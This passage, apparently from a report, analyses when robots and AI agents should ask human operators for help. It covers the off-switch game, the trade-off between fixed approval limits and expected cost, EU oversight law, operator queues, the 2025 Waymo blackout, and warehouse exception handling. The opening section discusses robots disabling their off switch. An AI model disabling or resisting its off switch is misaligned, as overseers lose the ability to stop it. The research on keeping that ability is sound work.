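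Human error has a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If that person wrongly stops the good action 27 per cent of the time and allows the bad one 12 per cent of the time, the advantage of waiting falls from 4 to about 1.4. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

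In the game, acting without permission and disabling the off switch are the same move, but in a warehouse they can be separate. A robot may act without asking while a nearby worker still has an emergency button that the robot's software can't override. Koetsier describes a handheld device from FORT Robotics that lets a manager stop a Digit robot instantly. If the robot can't control such a button, nobody has to rely on the robot's calculations to preserve it. The button doesn't help if the harm happens before anyone can press it.

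### Fixed limits or lowest expected cost

People who design robots disagree about whether some actions should always need approval, whatever the delay costs. The case against such limits is that the delays can be expensive or dangerous. If a company forbids its robots to make tight turns in the main aisle without approval, each question costs 25 dollars more than acting would have. A thousand such questions a year add 25,000 dollars, and much of that falls on the workers and robots stuck behind. When the delay puts people in danger, a ban can lead to an injury that the robot could have prevented.

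Defenders of limits reply that the robot's estimate of its own error may be wrong. Suppose it always estimates 10 per cent, but in some cases the true figure is 40. Asking saves 95 dollars in each of those cases, so the ban saves money overall if they occur more than about one time in five. A supporter of expected cost can answer that a robot with an accurate estimate needs no ban, because at that break-even rate the true average is 16.25 per cent, which is exactly the threshold for asking in the main aisle.

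The reply works for tight turns, which happen often enough for a company to count the mistakes, but it is much weaker for rare and severe harms. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if nobody had come to serious harm in that time, the company could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such harm happens less than once in about 22,000 hours. A fleet of 500 robots could work that many hours in two days. For such harms, a company has to rely on the robot's estimate long before it can check whether the estimate is accurate.

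Fazl Barez, an AI researcher, wants to take such decisions away from the AI model. In Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, he calls for zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, and for a physical emergency brake. Simple safety hardware can meet standards that learned software doesn't come close to meeting. Automation World reports that Digit's safety controller meets "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The learned detector that Liu and colleagues tested with OpenVLA missed 13 of 75 failures. These figures measure different things, but the gap is a good reason not to make a learned detector the only protection against injury.

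Fixed limits work best on things a simple sensor can check, such as distance or speed. Many dangerous actions have no such clear boundary. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. Banning all pouring would make the robot much less useful in a kitchen, while a ban on pouring onto people depends on the robot recognising a hand. Pappas and his colleagues want robots to have both clearer rules and better judgment about context.

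### Approving emergency actions in advance

A company can keep its fixed limits and still avoid some of the harm from waiting if a person approves certain emergency actions beforehand. A site manager might decide that when the fire alarm sounds, any robot near an exit may drive up to five metres away at walking pace, as long as its scanner detects nobody in the way. The robot can then move without asking, because the manager made the decision earlier, when there was time to think it over.

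In the off-switch game, suppose the delay cost is 6, and a person has approved the action in advance for situations where it turns out well 95 per cent of the time. Acting in those situations is worth 8.5, while asking and waiting is worth 3.5. In all other situations the ban on acting alone stays in force, and the robot waits even when acting is better on average. For example, if the action has a 0.8 probability of turning out well, waiting is worth 2 less than acting, but people don't have to trust the robot's estimate.

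The conditions that trigger an emergency action need as much care as the action. A trigger should be a clear signal, such as a fire alarm. A condition like "if someone appears to be in danger" relies on the software's judgment, which the limit was supposed to replace. The safest actions to allow are those at the top of the table of holding states, such as lowering a load onto clear floor, because a person can easily reverse them after a false alarm. Managers should also review each use, since a trigger that fires every day has become a routine exception to the ban.

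No list will cover every emergency. A ban on acting alone needs a fallback action for when nobody answers, as the users' prohibitions did in Electric Elves. In most unlisted cases, the fallback should be to wait in the safest state the robot can reach.

### Legal duties of human oversight

European law requires human oversight of some robots, but it generally doesn't require a person to approve each action. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A two-legged robot could fall if its power were cut, so a button that did only that would be a poor way to meet the requirement. The Act comes closer to a fixed limit on acting alone for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, because two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts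 on it. The EU has not yet begun to apply the high-risk rules to AI built into machinery.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive in early 2027. For autonomous mobile machines, it requires, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop or restart the machine or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must also receive a warning about dangerous situations that need intervention. The regulation sets no threshold for when the robot should ask for help and no deadline for the supervisor to answer.

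It is less clear who is responsible when waiting causes harm. Barez notes that nobody has yet tested product liability and consumer protection law in cases where an AI-controlled robot causes harm. If a robot blocks an exit during a fire because it obeyed a ban and waited for approval, a court may have to decide whether to blame the manufacturer, the company that set the ban or the operator who didn't answer.

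## Many robots sharing one operator

An operator may fail to answer in time because other robots asked first. Until now, the robot with the chilled goods has had the operator to itself. Suppose instead that several robots share one operator, who takes questions in order of arrival and needs three minutes for each. A robot with n questions ahead of it waits 3(n + 1) minutes on average. In the side bay, where waiting costs 2 dollars a minute, the escalation threshold is then:

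p* = 0.01 + (1 + 6(n + 1)) / 400

| Questions ahead | Average wait | Threshold in the side bay | Threshold in the main aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 minutes | 2.75% | 16.25% |
| 1 | 6 minutes | 4.25% | 31.25% |
| 2 | 9 minutes | 5.75% | 46.25% |
| 3 | 12 minutes | 7.25% | 61.25% |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 8.75% | 76.25% |
| 5 | 18 minutes | 10.25% | 91.25% |

A robot in the side bay with a 10 per cent chance of error should ask if four or fewer questions are ahead of it, and act alone if there are five or more. With ten questions ahead, asking would cost 71 dollars on average, while acting would cost 40.

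### The delay a question causes other robots

This calculation includes only the robot's own delay. With four questions ahead of it, the robot saves 5 dollars by asking, because asking costs 35 dollars and acting costs 40. But every robot that joins the queue behind it waits three minutes longer. If two robots join, their extra waiting costs 12 dollars in total, and the fleet would have been better off if the robot that asked had acted instead.

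*Distributionally Robust Observable Strategic Queues* (Wang, Narayana Prasad and colleagues, 2022) describes Naor's classic model of this problem. Customers arrive at random, see how long the queue is, and either join it or leave. Each gets a reward R for being served and loses C for every minute spent waiting or being served. A self-interested customer joins if the number already there is below Rμ/C, rounded down, where μ is the number of customers served per minute. Naor proved that this cutoff is never lower than the best one for all customers together, and it is often higher.

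For the robot in the side bay, R is 35 dollars, the 36-dollar value of the answer minus 1 dollar for the question. Waiting costs C = 2 dollars a minute, and the operator answers μ = 1/3 of a question a minute, so a self-interested robot stops asking when five questions are already with the operator. If questions arise at 80 per cent of the rate the operator can handle, the best cutoff for the whole fleet is three by Naor's formula. The fleet then gains about 30 dollars an hour more than with a cutoff of five.

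A company can get the same result without a central controller by adding a surcharge for each question to the robots' calculations. Any amount between 11 and 17 dollars makes each robot stop asking at three. But an outside firm that ran the support desk and set the fee to maximise its income would charge 23 dollars, and the robots would stop at two. The model assumes all questions are equally valuable and no robot leaves the queue after joining. Robots with timeouts do leave, which makes the queue shorter than the model predicts.

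### Learning a threshold that depends on the queue

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues study a program that learns such a threshold while it works. A language model answers one question per round, and the program either accepts the answer or sends the question to human experts. In the main tests, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for sending a question to the experts, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts cleared one question in 35 per cent of rounds, and the queue could hold eight questions.

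The best policy is to ask when the model's chance of error exceeds the marginal cost of one more queued question, which is 0.25 for the experts' work plus whatever the question adds to later costs. The last question in a run is the easiest case because it can't delay others. If the queue is empty, the question waits an average of 1.9 rounds, which adds about 0.06, so the program should ask if the chance of error is above 31 per cent. If four questions are already waiting, it waits 13.3 rounds and the threshold is 65 per cent. Earlier in the run, the threshold for an empty queue is at least 31 per cent, because the question may delay later ones.

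The program starts with no data on how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It gets this data only from the experts' delayed answers, so a long queue also slows learning. Like the robot that stopped asking in dim light, it could also stop asking after one unlucky answer. To avoid this, the researchers' algorithm, KL-PBD, uses the lowest estimate of the model's accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the answers so far. This estimate is low when there are few answers, so the algorithm sends the experts more questions. The estimate moves towards the true accuracy as answers accumulate. The algorithm still weighs the estimate against the extra waiting a longer queue would cause, so it doesn't overload the experts with questions in order to learn.

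Because the algorithm has to learn the accuracies, its total cost is higher than that of a program that knew them from the start. In the worst case, this difference grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions lead to only about ten times the extra cost. The researchers prove that no method can do much better.

The tests of KL-PBD used two sets of maths problems, one set of medical exam questions and two small Qwen models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. On the medical questions, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 per cent of the time. A program that treated confidence as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much extra cost on these questions as the best version of KL-PBD.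 On the maths problems, where confidence was a better guide, that program did about as well as the standard version of KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when the experts were slow.

These tests involved no robots, and the experts were always right. Every waiting question also carried the same penalty for delay, although a delay would matter more for a robot stopped in a main aisle than for one in a side bay. The researchers drew the questions independently, so one hard question didn't make the next more likely to be hard, but in a warehouse a failed light or a wet floor can confuse many robots at once.

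### Which question to answer first

If only the operator can resolve the questions and each takes equally long, the operator should first answer the one with the highest delay cost per minute. Suppose one robot is waiting in the main aisle and another in the side bay. The total delay cost is $72 if the operator answers the aisle robot first, compared with $126 if the operator answers it second.

The choice is harder when robots might solve their own problems. Wang and colleagues study this case with several software agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. As in their single-agent example, each agent can also search records for its missing fact, and has a reason to ask early if it has other work to do. When agents could search repeatedly, giving an agent one more unit of other work raised the expected number of human answers under the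 best policy in at least 88 per cent of the settings tested. A busy agent that does what is best for itself therefore lengthens the queue for the others.

Letting agents withdraw questions can also give the person more questions to answer. An agent that has to stop searching once it asks may search first and ask only if the search fails. If it can withdraw its question, it can ask at once and keep searching while it waits. In one example, allowing withdrawal lowered the expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raised the chance that the person answered from 50 to 75 per cent. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask would consider this worse. Robots can use withdrawal too. If the object in the aisle rolls away, the robot should cancel its question before the operator spends three minutes on it.

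It would be convenient to give each question a priority score based on its own urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal. In their example, three agents have nothing else to do, and the person can answer one question per period:

- Agent A loses 4 per period of delay and has a 75 per cent chance of finding its own answer.
- Agent B loses 1 per period and has a 10 per cent chance.
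- Agent C loses 0.5 per period and can't find the answer itself.

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.135. When C joins, the person should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. While the person is answering B, A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free to help C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based on each agent alone would order them wrongly in one of them.

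The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the cost of each possible plan from smaller problems. It calculates the best expected cost for each task with a person to itself, and for each pair of tasks sharing one person. The difference is the added cost of sharing. If two robots can only wait for an answer, this added cost is the lower of their delay costs multiplied by the average time per answer. For the robots in the main aisle and the side bay, it would be 2 × 3, or 6 dollars, because the robot in the side bay has to wait its turn.

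Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 invented cases of three or four tasks each, small enough that they could calculate the lowest possible cost.

| Policy | Average cost above the best possible | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Ignore the fact that agents share a person | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
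| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

In these small cases, the biggest improvement came from weighing whether to search or ask, and accounting for the shared person added little on average. But the saving from accounting for sharing, compared with the policy that ignored it, rose from 2.3 per cent with four tasks to 12.1 per cent with 48. Always asking the most urgent question was 6.3 per cent worse than the best policy when the person was always available, and 60.1 per cent worse when the person was available a quarter of the time.

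They also had language-model agents make simulated purchases with a scripted person. When searching was expensive, the pairwise policy saved an average of 11.2 per cent compared with ignoring sharing if the person was rarely available, but nothing if the person was always available. Each setting had only ten cases and the savings varied widely, although the model had predicted a similar average of 9.4 per cent.

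The policy needs a central program that tracks the state of every task and has a rough estimate of how often the person is available. When that estimate was 20 percentage points too low, the policy did slightly worse than the one that didn't account for robots sharing an operator. The model also assumes that all answers and successful searches are correct, and nobody has tested the policy on physical robots. A warehouse's fleet software already tracks every robot's position and route, so it could supply much of the information the policy needs.

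### How many robots one person can supervise

Researchers have long tried to find a number for this, which they call fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a robot runs for 27 minutes between questions and each question takes three minutes, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is (27 + 3)/3 = 10.

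The formula is exact only if the robots take turns. If they ask at random times and the handling times also vary randomly, the average wait for an answer with ten robots is nine minutes instead of three. In the side bay, this longer wait raises the average threshold for asking from 2.75 to about 5.8 per cent. With five robots, the average wait is 4.6 minutes. A company that wants quick answers therefore has to give each operator fewer robots than the formula allows.

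Estimates of fan-out vary widely. In tests with simulated robots described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found little benefit beyond about eight per person. Other work puts the number at eight to twelve. In a search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it couldn't. In *HECTOR* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues had one operator coordinate 80 simulated robots, but the operator gave missions to the whole fleet and adjusted priorities, which takes much less attention than answering each robot's questions.

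Average workload can make a shared operator look more available than they are. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed on four tasks and calculated that one operator with ten such robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time. The paper notes that these averages do not rule out many robots asking at once or waiting a long time.

Sharing an operator can also make the operator's help worse. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) compared one person guiding four robots at once with the same person guiding them one at a time. For 20 scenes with a five-minute limit each, guiding four at once cut the maximum operator time from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots succeeded slightly less often. The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, in which teams sent physical robots to explore underground courses, allowed each team only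 one supervisor. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the operator's errors made up a significant share of the team's mistakes in the first two events. The causes included competition pressure, too little practice and controlling robots through several computers. Before the final, which it won, the team moved all the controls onto one computer.

Suppose pressure raises the warehouse operator's chance of error from 1 to 4 per cent when the queue is long. Every threshold in the first table then rises by three percentage points. The robot in the side bay should stop asking when three questions are ahead of it instead of five, even without counting the delay to others.

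Tiredness may lower the limit further. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested ways for remote operators to guide driverless vehicles past road works. It found that people could handle several requests at once, within limits, but its participants were alert and rested. The paper suggests that the number of vehicles per operator depends less on the controls than on how long a vehicle can be left alone and whether another operator can take over a missed request.

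### When many robots ask at once

Suppose an operator receives ten questions in an hour and takes three minutes to answer each one. If the questions arrive six minutes apart, no robot has to queue, and the total wait is 30 robot-minutes. If all ten arrive together, the first robot waits three minutes and the last waits 30, for a total of 165 robot-minutes. The operator works for half an hour in both cases.

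In *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2019), Daw, Hampshire and Pender analysed staffing for a remote support centre where requests arrive in batches. In their main example, a driverless car that expects trouble simulates several possible futures and sends them all to operators in advance. They showed that batches strongly affect how many operators a centre needs, so a company can't plan from the average number of requests alone. They also found that the centre would still need far fewer people than a fleet with a safety driver in every car.

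Peak demand for operators can far exceed average demand. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But an emergency lockdown could produce 147,000 requests at once. Even if every operator were on duty, each would have nearly eight requests to handle.

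### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation caused the blackout of 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some traffic lights had failed by noon, but that its cars crossed the dark junctions without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, it started returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and operators took longer to answer. Waymo's cars wait until somebody answers, so some of them stood still at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or bringing them back more quickly. It resumed service in most areas the next day.

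Waymo reported soon afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It later said in a filing that 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's rules. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to fetch the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is probably the number of stops. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation requests.

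*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. A Waymo car also stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The car at the substation fire was blocking traffic at about 2:20 pm, long before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably wasn't the cause.

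Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but didn't move the cars that were already stuck.

A second queue formed on the hotline that Waymo runs for the emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, 911 calls were about 40 per cent above average and the fire department's calls were 58 per cent above average. The blackout therefore slowed Waymo's answers and also made each minute of blocked road more dangerous.

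Waymo's later account points to the backlog. Outside experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting requests could have made the delays spiral. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car does not help until the car in front has moved, so operators need to know which car is blocking which. A priority score calculated for each car separately would miss this, for the same reason it failed in the example with agents A, B and C.

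Important figures are still missing. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If as many agents had been on duty in December and all of them had worked only on San Francisco, each would have had about 12 cars. Whether that is too many depends on how often the cars asked for help and how long each answer took. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their operators help.

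### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert. Such an alert is simple to design. If a company averages four questions of one kind every ten minutes, and they arrive independently, it will get twelve or more by chance in only about one in 1,100 ten-minute periods. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

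Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark traffic lights, according to Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at the company (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). In effect, one person answers the same question for every car in advance. The company has also given its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

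These changes are aimed at power cuts, but other events can affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, and a warning about dead traffic lights would not have helped them. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

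### Acting alone when the queue is long

If the threshold for asking rises with the queue, robots act alone more often when the operator is busy. This works well when the queue is long by chance. But if it is long because one event has confused many robots, each robot is also more likely to make a mistake, so the rule makes robots act alone more often when doing so is more dangerous.

A robot can partly correct for this by treating the queue as evidence. Suppose the lights in part of the warehouse are out 2 per cent of the time. During 80 per cent of that time, at least five questions are waiting, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. When the robot in the side bay finds five questions ahead of it, the chance that the lights are out is about 25 per cent. If its chance of error is 10 per cent normally and 40 per cent when the lights are out, its estimate should rise to about 17 per cent. This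 is above the threshold of 10.25 per cent, so the robot should still ask. Asking costs 41 dollars on average, and acting would cost about 70. A robot that kept its usual estimate of 10 per cent would act.

In the main aisle, even a short queue can make asking too expensive for a robot with a high chance of error. Suppose that chance is 30 per cent, so acting costs 120 dollars on average. With one question ahead of it, asking costs 125 dollars. Taking the goods back to the cold store costs 100 dollars, so the robot should do that. When the operator is overloaded, robots should compare acting with refusing the task or moving to a holding state, because a long queue raises the cost of asking but doesn't make acting safer.

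The operator can avoid much of the problem by answering once for the whole fleet. If twenty robots in the main aisle have the same question and the operator answers them all in three minutes, each loses 60 dollars to the delay and an average of 4 dollars to operator error. The total of 64 dollars is well below the 100 dollars each would lose by going back. The average loss from operator error is the same as with twenty separate answers, but there is now a 1 per cent chance that all twenty robots make the wrong turn together, losing 8,000 dollars in total.

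A shared answer also covers only what the robots have in common. When Waymo marks an area as blacked out, its cars receive the information that the traffic lights are dead, but each car must still assess the other traffic at its junction. During the December blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. Waymo's recall in November 2026 over a car following a police officer's directions suggests that this situation is difficult for a driverless car. Operators who no longer have to confirm that a light is out have more time to help at such junctions, provided the cars still ask.

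## How warehouses handle robot exceptions

A robot arm in a warehouse can often leave a difficult item on the shelf and move on to the next one without waiting for an answer, whereas a driverless car that can't make sense of a junction has to deal with the problem where it is. How much an exception delays a warehouse robot therefore depends largely on whether the robot can skip the item.

### One difficult pick, from the shelf to the stock record

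Suppose a customer orders a paperback from Amazon. The book is in a pod, a fabric bookcase about 2.5 metres tall with elastic bands across its compartments, and a mobile robot carries the pod to a picking station. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a robot arm that pulls items out of these pods with a suction cup. The arm worked in an active Amazon warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025.

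The first check happens before the pod reaches the station. Imaging towers photograph the compartments, and software assesses whether the robot could identify the book, whether other items block it, and whether there is room to move it out and the suction cup could grip it. If the book fails any of these criteria, the request goes to a person at a manual station.

If the book passes, one arm at the robot's station lifts the elastic bands, and the robot uses a camera on the other arm to compare the items inside with reference pictures. The robot declines the pick if it isn't confident enough about which item is the book, if it can't find a way to grip it without hitting something, or if the book is stuck under or behind another item. Otherwise it tries to pick up the book. When the pressure in the suction cup shows a weak grip, the robot tries again, up to three times. If the book starts to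 drag a neighbouring item out, the robot stops and puts both back.

When the robot declines a pick, it releases the pod immediately, and the warehouse software sends the request to a manual station. Amazon says that Vulcan can ask a human partner to take over. But in the process that Park and colleagues describe, declining a pick is closer to refusing a task than to asking a question, because the robot doesn't wait for a reply and never receives the person's advice.

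The last step is keeping the stock record, the warehouse's list of what each compartment contains, accurate. A declined pick leaves the list correct, because the book hasn't moved. If the robot pulls out two items, the second is on a conveyor but is still listed in the pod, so somebody has to return it or correct the list. An item the robot can't find may be hidden or missing, so a site that marks it as missing after one failed search will lose track of stock still on its shelves. Amazon's imaging towers also help with this. They photograph pods again after visits to nearby stations, and the company uses the pictures to check its records.

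### What the 91 per cent measures

Park and colleagues report that the picking robot handled more than 12,000 requests over six months. They also report a success rate of 91 per cent, based on a smaller set of results from January to March 2025.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Declined, because the robot found no safe plan | 1,270 | 19.4% |
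| Bands didn't open, or the system failed | 134 | 2.0% |
| Robot tried to take the item out | 5,157 | 78.6% |
| Robot succeeded | 4,690 | 71.5% |

The robot declined nearly one in five of the requests it received, even though all of them had passed the check on the photographs. It succeeded in 91 per cent of its attempts, so it completed less than 72 per cent of the requests. Without the check, it failed to find a plan for more than 60 per cent of requests. Park and colleagues say the system can handle up to 80 per cent of customer requests. If that many pass the check, the robot would complete about 57 per cent of all requests.

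Some of the robot's failures do more harm than others. In 308 of the 467 failures, it didn't get the item out, which mainly wastes time. It pulled out more than one item in 121, took the wrong item in 16, and damaged something in 7. Declining a doubtful pick avoids these more harmful mistakes.

When the arm declines a pick, it can start on the next pod, but a mobile robot has to take the declined pod to another station. Park and colleagues warn that these extra trips could congest the warehouse floor. Retrying reduces the number of trips. By tracking the items with its camera and adjusting its movements, the arm completed 243 picks that would otherwise have failed, which raised its success rate from 86 to 91 per cent.

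### When another try takes a few seconds

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Amazon robot, which puts new items into the same kind of pod. Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts and found that the robot succeeded in 85.9 per cent. In another 9.3 per cent, it couldn't fit the item in but kept hold of it, and a conveyor returned the item to a storage rack for another attempt. The remaining 4.8 per cent were defects, and in most of these an item fell on the floor.

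Attempts that ended with the item back on the conveyor took 18 to 20 seconds on average, compared with 11 to 14 seconds for successful ones. Because a failed attempt takes so little time, even a perfect answer from a person would have to arrive within seconds to be worth the wait.

But saving a few seconds can lead to a larger loss. In 4.8 per cent of attempts, the robot fails to pull the elastic bands completely out of the way. It still tries to push the item in, because this takes only 1 to 4 more seconds and works 60 per cent of the time. These cases account for 19 per cent of all dropped items, so the robot drops something in about 15 per cent of attempts with a band in the way and about 3 per cent of the others.

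Suppose a completed stow is worth 12 seconds of the robot's time, which is what each item takes at the target rate of 300 an hour. Carrying on then gains about 7 seconds on average and uses at least 1, leaving at most 6. That is not enough if a dropped item does more harm than losing about 40 seconds of robot time. The limit is somewhat higher counting the time needed to return an item to the rack, but a worker who has to find the item, check it for damage and correct the stock record could easily take longer. Hudson and colleagues also conclude that the robot should no longer carry on in these cases as the system grows, and they are developing software to predict when it should give up.

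The same robot offers the closest example in these warehouses of a threshold that changes with circumstances. Its planning software chooses which item to put where by estimating how each attempt would affect the number of items stowed per hour:

Expected rate = p × (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N / (T + t₀)

N is the number of items stowed so far, T is the time taken to stow them, and p is the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The attempt takes t₁ if it succeeds and t₀ if it fails. An attempt is attractive if it raises the expected stowing rate above the current rate, N/T.

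When the robot has to push other items aside before stowing one, a successful attempt takes 13.7 seconds on average and a failed one takes 19.7. For a robot that stows 224 items an hour, the average in March 2025, such an attempt raises the long-run rate only if the chance of success is above about 89 per cent. If nearly full pods have slowed the robot to 150 items an hour, a chance of 66 per cent is enough. The robot therefore takes more risks when it is stowing slowly, because it would otherwise have stowed fewer items in the time a doubtful attempt takes.

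In a randomised test at one station, the robot stowed 326 items an hour with this method and 308 with an older one that ranked types of movement by their past success. To gather training data, the software also made riskier attempts up to 5 per cent of the time, which is one way to address the problem of selective labels.

The robot uses this threshold to decide whether to try an item or skip it, and no person is involved. The threshold depends on the robot's output, not on when an order is due or how many workers are free. The formula also treats a dropped item the same as one returned safely to the rack, because neither adds to N.

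Amazon's Robin arms, which sort packages, use predictions in a simpler way. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes software that scores and ranks possible ways of picking up a package. The arm carries out the highest-ranked one that it can complete without a collision. If there is none, the conveyor clears the pile and brings the next. The score determines what the arm tries first but isn't used to decide when it should call for help. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports that software that adjusted the planned grip and the choice of suction cups reduced failures by 20 per cent over two million picks at test stations. All of these arms handle so many items that preventing a small share of failures can save more work than answering questions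 about them.

### Remote help in six seconds

Plus One Robotics makes vision software for parcel-handling arms. Its chief executive, Erik Nieves, told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that the software calls a remote operator when its confidence falls below a threshold. The operator sees what the robot sees and tells it which parcel to pick next. This usually takes about six seconds.

Some questions are even simpler. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, an operator receives a picture of an empty container and clicks "Empty", and the robot moves on to the next one. The operator says they can control 20 or more robots at once.

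Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* reports that operators respond in 2 to 5 seconds, the robot stands still for 5 to 10 seconds, and remote help solves more than 98 per cent of the problems. In its sample of 60 robots at five customers, people stepped in on 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or one in 66.

Nieves says that parcel arms have to make at least 25 picks a minute. At that speed, these numbers roughly imply that a robot would need help about every two and a half minutes and would be stopped for 3 to 6 per cent of the time. An operator with 20 such robots would be busy about 70 per cent of the time. If requests came at random, each robot would stand still for about 16 seconds on average, which is longer than the company reports. The sampled robots may work more slowly than 25 picks a minute, or each operator may have fewer of them.

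The company's cost comparison is harder to accept because it doesn't match the savings the company reports. The comparison puts the cost of 300,000 interventions at $15 million when workers in the warehouse do them and $750,000 when they are done remotely, a difference of $47.50 each. At that rate, the company's 3.8 million remote interventions in 2023 would have saved customers about $180 million. The company says they saved nearly $5 million, or about $1.30 each.

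Every remote intervention costs $2.50 whether or not it saves a visit, so the two claims are consistent only if about one in 13 interventions replaced a worker's visit. That is possible, because a worker might clear several problems in one visit, but the company doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. All of these numbers come from the company, which sells remote help, and there seem to be no independent measurements.

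Warehouses that use remote help still need workers on site. If operators failed to solve just under 2 per cent of the problems, the sampled robots would still have needed up to 76,000 visits, or one for every 3,300 picks. Plus One Robotics points out that in a warehouse of 500,000 square feet (about 46,000 square metres), just walking to a stopped robot can take significant time.

Some exceptions follow a fixed rule and never reach a remote operator. When an arm accidentally picks up two parcels, one version of the software, made for carriers such as DHL, runs the conveyor backwards and drops them into a reject bin. The arm keeps working, and an employee separates the parcels later. In another version, the arm holds one parcel until the other has moved away, then puts it down.

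Nieves also describes a case where the robot could carry on but shouldn't. If a box bursts, the robot might pick up each loose item and put it on a conveyor built for whole parcels, which would cause problems later in the process. The company therefore leaves some interventions out of its training data, because a robot that learned from them might become confident about picking up loose items and stop asking, even with the same threshold.

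### What a mobile robot reports

Mobile robots usually get their jobs and routes from a central program called fleet control. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), known as VDA 5050, is a voluntary standard for the messages between the robots and this program. Two German industry associations developed it so that robots from different manufacturers could work in the same building. Version 3.0.0 defines four error levels.

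| Level | Example | Current job | New jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Dirty laser scanner | Can continue | Can accept |
| Urgent | Low battery | Can continue | Can accept |
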